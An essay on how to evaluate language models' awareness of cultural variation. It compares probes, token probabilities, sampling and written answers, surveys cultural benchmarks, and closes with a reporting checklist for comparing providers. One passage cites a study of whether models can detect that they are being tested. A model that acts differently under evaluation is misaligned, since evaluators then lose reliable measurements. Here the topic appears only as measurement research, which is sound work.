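The best evidence that a model's output can differ from its internal state comes from a study of mythology. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) listed 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and the figure who fills each role in ten cultures. They could use all but a few of the resulting 270 names for scoring. They tested 18 open-weight models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters in three main ways.

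| Test | What the model receives | What counts as right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A name and a role, but no culture | A classifier identifies the culture from the model's internal state | 79% |
| Selection | A culture, a role and ten names | The right option has the highest first-token probability | 67% |
| Free writing | A culture and a role | The model writes the right name for most of five wordings | 26% |

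A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal state, the list of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. Here the researchers trained the probe to identify which of the ten cultures a name belongs to, using the numbers for some of the names, and tested it on the rest. The score comes from the layer that worked best.

The usual objection to probes is that they can find information the model doesn't use. The classifier learns its own rule from labelled examples, and the model may not follow that rule when it answers. Some of the information may also be trivial, since Finnish names are often recognizable from their spelling. A classifier that saw only the letters of each name got 60% right. Probes that read the models' internal states scored about 19 points higher on average, but for one of the 18 models the probe didn't clearly beat the spelling classifier.

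Chelombitko and colleagues accept that the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, so they added an activation patching experiment. They took the internal state from a prompt about one culture, put it into the same layer during a prompt about another, and checked whether the model now preferred the first culture's name. Preferences flipped most often when the state was swapped in the last quarter of the layers. This shows that the output depends on the internal state there, but swapping the whole state so late replaces nearly everything that determines the next word. A flip would be likely even if the model didn't use the information the probe had found.

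They conclude that the models hold the cultural distinctions but lose them when producing words. I find the evidence for the first claim stronger. The probe and the selection test both supply the names, while free writing requires the model to recall them. People also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. When a model got all five wordings wrong, its answers shared a first word only 1.1% of the time. If a dominant name such as Zeus were replacing the right one, the wrong answers should agree more often. A model that couldn't recall the name would also produce scattered guesses. In the selection test, though, errors clearly favoured a dominant tradition: 49% of those on Roman names went to the Greek counterpart.

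The last two rows of the table are the most useful for checking a substitute because they compare token probabilities with written answers. The published scores rank the 18 models in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. But the models wrote far fewer names than they could select. Gemma-4-31B, for example, selected 95% and wrote 43%. Free writing can therefore rank models almost correctly while missing more than half of the names a model has learned.

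Asking in another language recovered some of the missing names. Counting a name as found if the model wrote it in response to either the English or the native-language wordings raised the share found by 8 percentage points over the better language alone. An evaluator can combine answers from both languages in the same way with a closed model.

### Missing or overridden knowledge

A wrong cultural answer can mean that the model never learned the custom, or that something else overrode that knowledge. *CultureLens*, the benchmark introduced in *The Culture Within*, distinguishes these causes using 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is not to open it straight away. The researchers asked models what the host should do, with and without a false statement that people there open gifts immediately.

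Across the models, the false statement cut the share of right answers in a two-option test from 76–87% to 29–44%. To check whether the models knew the customs despite their wrong answers, the researchers stopped them from drawing on the false statement while computing an answer, but left it in the prompt. The table gives the share of freely written answers that fitted the documented custom, with situations grouped by whether the model had answered correctly when told only the country.

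| Model | Earlier answer | With the false statement | With the statement blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | 25.5% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Right | 17.6% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Wrong | 7.0% | 25.8% |

Blocking the false statement brought back most of the model's earlier answers and few others, so the statement had overridden the model's knowledge without erasing it.

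An evaluator of a closed model can partly check whether the statement is overriding the model's answer by deleting it from the prompt and asking again. In the experiment, leaving the statement out gave almost the same overall results as blocking it. But this works only for text that the evaluator controls. If a hidden system prompt or later training overrides the answer, the evaluator has nothing to delete and can't tell from the written answers whether the custom was overridden or never learned.

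However, output and internal state are somewhat related. *The Culture Within* also measured how far naming a country moved the internal state just before the answer. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, as if that were already their default. When naming a country moved the state more, it also tended to add more right answers, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. The size of this shift is a promising white-box companion to the entropy drop, since it measures a response to the country without depending on a few answer words.

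### Borrowing another model's probabilities

When a model withholds its token probabilities, some researchers use those of a different model. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 2 the same questions. They kept GPT-4's answer and used Llama 2's confidence in its own answer as the confidence score. Llama 2 was not given GPT-4's answer.

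For GPT-4, the method worked slightly better than asking the model how sure it was, raising AUROC from about 0.65 to 0.66. For the weaker GPT-3.5, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.71. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the same questions tend to be hard for different models. GPT-4's correctness on a question had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the largest Llama 2, but only 0.19 with that of a smaller Llama 2, which was a worse stand-in.

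This method cannot measure a closed model's entropy drop. The stand-in's probabilities would be the same whether the closed model was GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or anything else, so every closed model would get the same Δ, which would be Llama 2's.

Later methods give the stand-in the closed model's answer. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) used open-weight models to score AI agents' tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to other software. On one family of closed models, the stand-in's AUROC for spotting wrong calls was 0.72 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for repeated sampling. Sampling did badly because 94% to 96% of the repeated calls were identical, and identical calls give no hint of which ones are wrong. This is less of a problem in a cultural test, where identical answers are themselves a result.

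Reading a model's answer isn't enough to measure its variational awareness. Models A and B from the driving example both write "right" when no country is named, although A's probabilities are close to the real split and B's are not. A stand-in that gives "right" a probability of 0.65 would give both answers the same score, 0.65.

Hayes and colleagues trained a model to judge whether other models' answers were correct, and it reached an AUROC of 0.86. The spread of five answers sampled from an untrained stand-in scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Training helped, but it requires answers marked right or wrong. The open driving question has no single right answer, so such a model would have nothing to predict.

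A stand-in could also learn to imitate the closed model. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sampled several answers to each prompt from a closed model and trained a small model to produce similar ones. It kept only the answers that agreed most with each other, which suits its aim of detecting errors but would distort a test of cultural awareness. If a closed model answered "right" 70 times and "left" 30 times, this filter would tend to discard the "left" answers, and the imitation would look more certain than the original. Training on all the answers would avoid this, but for the questions already sampled, the evaluator could count the answers instead of training an imitation.

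Stand-ins are still useful in a cultural evaluation for choosing which answers about named countries a human should check first.

### From open models to closed ones

Even after carefully validating a substitute on open models, an evaluator must still assume that it works the same way on closed ones. Chelombitko and colleagues say that their main result applies directly only to the open models they tested, because every instrument except free writing needs access to a model's internals. *The Culture Within* likewise warns that larger or proprietary models may resist false statements more often.

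For mythology, the probe and free writing rank 14 of the 18 models similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.78. Adding the other four, all Gemma 4 models, reduces the correlation to 0.02, because they have some of the lowest probe scores and some of the highest writing scores. An evaluator who had tested only the first 14 models, from seven families, would have had good reason to infer probe scores from written answers, but would have been wrong about Gemma 4. The same could happen with a closed model, which also comes from an untested family.

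Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found similar differences when measuring whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. Manek compared probes with the models' own written classifications. The two methods ranked three Gemma 2 models identically, but for six Qwen 2.5 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of −0.6. Model size had no consistent effect. Both scores fell as the Gemma models got larger, while the Qwen scores rose and fell.

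An evaluator can estimate this risk by leaving out one model family at a time, predicting the substitute's bias from the others, and checking the prediction on the family left out. The largest error is a better guide than the average error to what could happen on a closed model. Even the largest error may understate the risk, because flagship closed models are probably much larger than most of the open models in such studies and were trained differently.

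Chelombitko and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that normally use it, so their results may not hold when it is on. In a validation study, the reference for a reasoning model has to be an average over many runs. Sampling will match that reference almost automatically, but stated shares and sorted replies still need testing against it.

The best models for checking a substitute are closed models that return some token probabilities. GPT-4o did so in 2025, and the 20 tokens it listed consistently included the answer letters in tests for *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables. As of December 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna return them with reasoning off. An evaluator can run the whole validation on these three, then turn reasoning on and repeat the sampling. If the sampled Δ falls from 0.6 to 0.1 bits, agreement found with reasoning off is weak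 evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons. Anthropic offers no model that returns token probabilities and could be used in the same way for Claude Fable 5.2.

As a check on any closed model, the evaluator can correlate the Δ from sampling with the Δ from stated shares across questions, and compare the result with the same correlation on the open models. If the correlation is about 0.6 on every open model but 0.1 on the closed one, at least one substitute is behaving differently on the closed model, and the validation from the open models doesn't apply to it. A similar correlation is weaker evidence that the validation does apply, since both substitutes could have changed in the same way.

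## Comparing cultural competence across providers

A ranking by variational awareness would help people choose between GPT, Claude and Gemini for users in many countries. Token probabilities can't be used to produce one because the providers withhold them for their flagship models. The published white-box results cover open-weight models, mostly small or mid-sized ones. Saha and colleagues measured the entropy drop on one 8-billion-parameter model. *The Culture Within* found an American default inside three open models, with other English-speaking countries close to it, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on GPT-6 Astra.

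*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), a study of how readily models agree with users in different languages, tested only open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters because closed models don't expose the log-probabilities its test needs. It adds that speakers of languages with little training text often depend on small models that run on their own devices. Those users need such results, but the results don't show how large closed models compare.

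Accuracy is still comparable across providers, and it is tempting to let it stand in for awareness. Saha and colleagues saw "not much correlation" between the two. Across the five countries in their results, the correlation works out at about −0.6, though five countries and one model are too few to establish anything. To justify the swap, an evaluator would need a correlation across many models. One pair of results points the other way. On the harder version of *CulturalBench*, a test of cultural knowledge, Llama 3.1 got 36.0% right with 8 billion parameters and 54.6% with 70 billion. In the ICML study of patterns across 170 countries, an 8-billion Llama beat its 70-billion sibling. (The Llama versions may differ.)

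In general, a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its uncertainty. On one task, Ye and colleagues found that InternLM-7B was right 43.7% of the time and MPT-7B 24.4%, yet InternLM-7B was very slightly less certain.

### How mixed scoring changes a ranking

Even a comparison of accuracy is misleading if the evaluator scores open models by their token probabilities and closed models by their text. In Ye and colleagues' check on the MMLU exam, Qwen-72B scored 73.55% from logits and 70.29% from samples. A closed model that scored 72% by sampling would be 1.6 points below Qwen-72B's logit score but 1.7 points above its sampled score, which is the only one of the two measured in the same way as the closed model's.

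No standard correction can fix this error, because its direction varies by model. Qwen-72B scored higher when graded on its logits, but the smallest Llama 2 scored six points higher on the same exam when graded on its written answers rather than its first tokens.

Scoring closed models from samples and open models from logits usually puts the closed models at a disadvantage on the entropy drop, Δ, because small samples understate Δ for a model with strong variational awareness. An equally aware open model's score would not be understated.

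### What existing benchmarks do

*IndoCulture* (2024) mixes the two kinds of scoring in one table. Its 2,429 questions, written by people from 11 Indonesian provinces, each give the start of a short story and three possible continuations. For open models, the researchers computed the probability of each full continuation in a sentence completion test, and took the most probable of the letters A, B and C in a multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not return an overall probability for a sentence, so the researchers left them out of the completion test and scored their multiple-choice answers by the first letter each model wrote.

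They also had three models answer 200 of the questions in writing, with an explanation, and marked the answers by hand.

| Model | Multiple choice, all questions | How the researchers scored it | Written answers, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.9% | First letter written | 69.5% |
| Llama-3 Instruct (70B) | 73.3% | Most probable letter | 70.5% |
| Merak (7B) | 53.2% | Most probable letter | 29.5% |

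GPT-4 leads Llama-3 in the mixed comparison but trails it when both write their answers. This looks like the reversal, but the evidence is weak, since with 200 questions each score has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-4's score also fell 6.4 points between the two tests even though it came from written text both times, so the smaller sample and the request for an explanation could easily account for Llama-3's 2.8-point drop.

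Merak's fall of almost 24 points is much too large for that explanation. Its written score is below the 33.3% expected from guessing, so it probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions. *IndoCulture* treats this as a warning against relying on token probabilities alone. Comparing Merak's token-probability score of 53.2% with GPT-3.5's 62.7% would have made the two models seem fairly close.

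Leaving the completion scores blank for closed models was the right decision, but it means GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can be compared with other models only on multiple choice. Komodo, a model built for Indonesian, does worse in that format, scoring 36.1% compared with 46.1% on completion.

*Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (2025) tested open and closed models on questions that native speakers wrote about their own countries, using multiple choice and sentence completion. All the possible answers make sense, but only one fits the culture, according to MBZUAI's *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark*. Anyone reusing these results needs to know which format produced each closed model's score, because scoring a completion by likelihood requires the probability of a sentence the evaluator supplies. Even interfaces that return token probabilities generally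 do so only for text the model wrote.

*Global PIQA* (2025) handles the problem best. More than 350 researchers wrote or checked its questions, which cover 141 language varieties. It has a likelihood format for base models and a written format for chat models, and its main results use the written format for both open and closed chat models. The researchers still decline to compare open and closed models directly, citing *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* Their chart of open models shows the top closed systems only as a "skyline" of dashed lines for reference. Most readers will compare the two groups anyway, and the paper mentions a gap. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 84.9% on the questions written separately for each language, and some closed systems passed 90%.

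A second set of questions in *Global PIQA* helps separate cultural knowledge from language ability. It has the same 103 questions in nearly every language, with as little cultural content as possible. In Lingala, the best score was 92% on this set and 72% on the questions that Lingala speakers wrote. The drop is more striking because random guessing would score 25% on the shared questions, which have four options, and 50% on the locally written ones, which have two. However, the difficulty of the locally written questions varies across languages.

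Mixed scoring also occurs outside cultural research. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) measured uncertainty in models that read images. It used token probabilities for open models and asked three closed models to write down a likelihood for each option. As a check, it reports that the resulting prediction sets contained the right answer as often as they should. Conformal prediction, the method used to build these sets, guarantees this for almost any scores, however poor, so the check is little evidence that the written likelihoods resemble token probabilities.

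### Three designs for a comparison

The evaluator can use one black-box measure for every model, giving them all the same prompts and scoring only the text, even when a model's logits are available. This takes more calls and discards the most exact data. For the 25-question entropy test with 50 samples per prompt, six models need 45,000 calls. But because the scoring is the same, every difference in the table comes from the models or their settings. This design is right for deciding which product to buy or deploy, because it measures what users will receive.

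*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) applied an entropy measure to closed models in this way. It had GPT, Claude and Gemini adapt maths problems to other cultures, then compared the variety of cultural items before and after. Variety fell for all 21 combinations of model and language, on average by 0.22 bits for Gemini, 0.21 for Claude and 0.19 for GPT. Correcting for small samples moved the overall average from −0.206 to −0.250 bits, a bigger change than the gap between any two providers. The results are therefore good evidence that variety falls, but not good enough to rank the three providers. Because the study measures only the variety of a model's output, it doesn't test variational awareness either.

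A comparison can use two separate tables, one with black-box scores for every model and one with white-box scores for the models that allow them. The second table can include the three OpenAI models that still return token probabilities. This roughly doubles the work, and some readers will merge the tables despite any warning. But readers can use the models that appear in both tables to see how closely the two measures agree. This design suits research, which aims to understand cultural awareness itself as well as compare products.

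To predict the white-box score Δ for closed models, the evaluator validates a substitute measure on open models and uses the relationship between the two. Suppose eight open models lie near a straight line, and predictions from it typically miss by 0.06 bits. A closed model with a predicted Δ of 0.30 bits then has a 95% prediction interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.46. If another closed model has a predicted Δ of 0.42 bits, the difference is 0.12 with a margin of about 0.21, so the evaluator can't tell which model scores higher. Even these margins assume that closed models follow the same line as open ones.

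Prediction also can't improve a ranking of closed models. If the predicted score rises with a single black-box score, both scores rank the models in the same order. Prediction is useful only for estimating roughly where a closed model falls among open ones on the Δ scale, so an evaluator should choose it only when someone needs that estimate and will accept the wide interval.

### Scores that move with the wording

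Even with a single measure, the question format can affect scores more than the choice of model. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests 29 open and closed models on the same 1,696 questions in two formats. The easy version asks the model to choose from four options. The hard version asks whether each option is true or false, and gives credit only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one.

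Part of that fall occurs because a model must get all four judgements right. A model that got 88.5% of single judgements right, with independent errors, would get all four right 61.4% of the time. But guessing can also raise scores on the easy version. Chiu and colleagues got 40.4% on it with a rule that ignored the question and chose the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name.

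Examples in the prompt can also change the result. *BLUCK* (Kabir, Mahim and colleagues, 2025) scored every model by the option it wrote in answer to exam questions from Bangladesh. On the culture questions, GPT-4o scored 72.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.7%. With five solved examples in the prompt, both scored 75.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 60.4% to 70.7%.

Answers to questions about values are even less stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number, neither of which affects the meaning. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

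Khan and colleagues also ran a hiring test, in which models rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers varied four features of the test: whether the models compared two letters or rated each alone, whether they had to give reasons, how many points the rating scale had, and whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Testing each feature on six cultural dimensions gave 24 combinations, and the ratings shifted significantly in 14 of them, compared with about one expected by chance.

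Khan and colleagues' clearest example retests a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers favoured some nationalities. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint every time. They conclude that the format largely produced the preferences. That is plausible, but a model may also choose a safe midpoint when one is available and still lean towards some nationalities, much as a hedged answer about driving can hide what the model's probabilities favour. Evaluators should run both formats and report both results.

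Khan and colleagues accept that scores may be stable in particular settings, and they don't claim that cultural evaluation is impossible. They recommend that researchers register their methods before collecting data.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, took up their work and separated two sources of instability, random sampling and the wording of the prompt. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys. For each model and question, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

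NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the prompt stays the same, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the average answers across models. When the ratio of noise to cultural difference is above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the differences between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases, including six of GPT-4o's ten questions.

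They also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by how far their people favour self-expression over survival and secular values over traditional ones. A friendlier or more combative system prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, the same as the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with neutral prompts. Mistral-7B moved the most, while one small Qwen model hardly moved. The broad pattern still held, with all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed landing in the self-expressive half of the map.

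The ratio describes a single run with one wording, and averaging over several wordings reduces the noise. Thirty unrelated wordings would cut the wording noise to 18% of its original size, but real wordings resemble one another, so the reduction would be smaller. An evaluator should also give every wording to every model and compare the models within each wording. In an invented example, model X beats model Y by an average of 4 points over ten wordings, with a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings. The 95% interval for the average gap is 0.4 to 7.6 points, so X is probably better on these questions. With only one wording, the evaluator would have about a one-in-five chance of finding Y ahead.

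### Settings that differ between providers

Nguyen and Ahmad's study also shows how hard it is to test providers under the same sampling settings. They ran open models at a temperature of 0 and closed models at their providers' defaults while varying the wording. Some of the variation they attribute to wording for GPT-4o may therefore be sampling noise, which the ratio then counts twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they recorded no sampling noise and say the true figure may be higher. Their ratios are a useful warning about the whole field, but they can't be used to rank providers by stability. Where flagship models don't allow changes to these settings, the evaluator should adjust the other models to match, which probably means a temperature of 1 and no cut-off.

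**Reasoning and web search.** *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,610 practical problems from 51 regions, using one text-based measure throughout.

| Model | Reasoning | Web search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | No | 37.59% |
| GPT-5 | Low | No | 37.24% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Up to 1,024 tokens | No | 36.70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Off | No | 36.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Automatic | No | 37.89% |
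| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Automatic | Yes | 44.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 128 tokens | Yes | 39.27% |

Without web search, more reasoning barely helped GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, presumably because reasoning can't supply local facts a model never learned. With search, Gemini did much better when it could reason freely. Search added 6.6 points, several times the gap between the three providers without it, so a comparison that left search on for only one of them would mostly measure the effect of search. Reasoning may affect answers about values differently, since asking for reasons significantly shifted ratings on three of the six dimensions in Khan and colleagues' hiring test.

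Reasoning effort settings aren't equivalent across providers. *Global PIQA* gave Gemini and Claude a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens and set GPT-5.4 to "medium", which may not be the same amount. Chiu and colleagues left reasoning models out of their comparison of providers by region because including them might have been unfair. Excluding them is no longer practical because some flagship models always reason. The evaluator can compare models at their default settings, which suits most buyers, or at equal cost per question.

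Closed products can include hidden instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a product's behaviour comes from the language model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls this the credit assignment problem. It allows that researchers could still compare closed models as complete commercial products if the versions stayed fixed, as long as they don't try to explain why one does better. Such a comparison is usually enough for someone choosing a product.

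The same paper cites a test of identifying prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Using dated model names reduces the risk that a model will change between runs. Kabir and colleagues used dated names for GPT and Claude but chose names ending in "latest" for Gemini, so a later run under the same name might test a different model. Testing all providers within the same few days also helps, as does repeating some of the questions at the end.

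As with MSQA, removing questions that current models find easy puts those models' successors at a disadvantage. For *CulturALL*, Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-Max. If two or more of these models answered correctly, annotators tried to make the question harder. None of the three was a Google model. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 and 1.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so even a slight selection effect could have decided the order.

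### Claims and the evidence they need

Some claims don't require ranking the models. For example, Eriksson and colleagues found that four models from three providers all understated the differences between societies by about half.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| X gives more right answers about Kenyan customs than Y | The same questions, wordings and text scoring for both, with an interval for the difference | Yes, for the versions tested |
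| X mentions variation or asks for the country more often than Y | Sorted replies to test and control questions | Yes, as a claim about products |
| X's sampled entropy drop is larger than Y's | Equal numbers of samples and matching randomness settings | Yes, but with unknown settings only as a claim about products |
| X has more variational awareness than Y, measured from token probabilities | Token probabilities from both models | Not for the flagships; yes for models that return them with reasoning off |
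| X's Δ would be about 0.3 bits | A substitute validated on several model families, with a prediction interval | Only as a rough estimate |
| X knows more about cultures, so it is more aware that they vary | Proof that accuracy and awareness rise together across models | Not on present evidence |
| X's values are closest to those of Sweden | The same result across wordings, option orders, scales and topics | Only if the result passes those checks |
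| X has improved since last year | The same test on both versions | Only if the old version is still available or someone saved its replies to the same prompts |
| Y does worse because of its training data | Access to the training data, and ideally models trained with and without it | No |

A report that compares providers should state:

- the exact name of each model, the interface, any intermediary and the dates of testing;
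- the settings for randomness, reasoning and web search, the system prompt, and which of these the provider fixed;
- how the evaluator scored each model, including whether any score came from probabilities;
- the number of questions, wordings and samples, and what happened to refusals and unusable replies;
- the scores for each wording, and an interval for every difference that supports a ranking;
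- which models helped to write, select or mark the questions.
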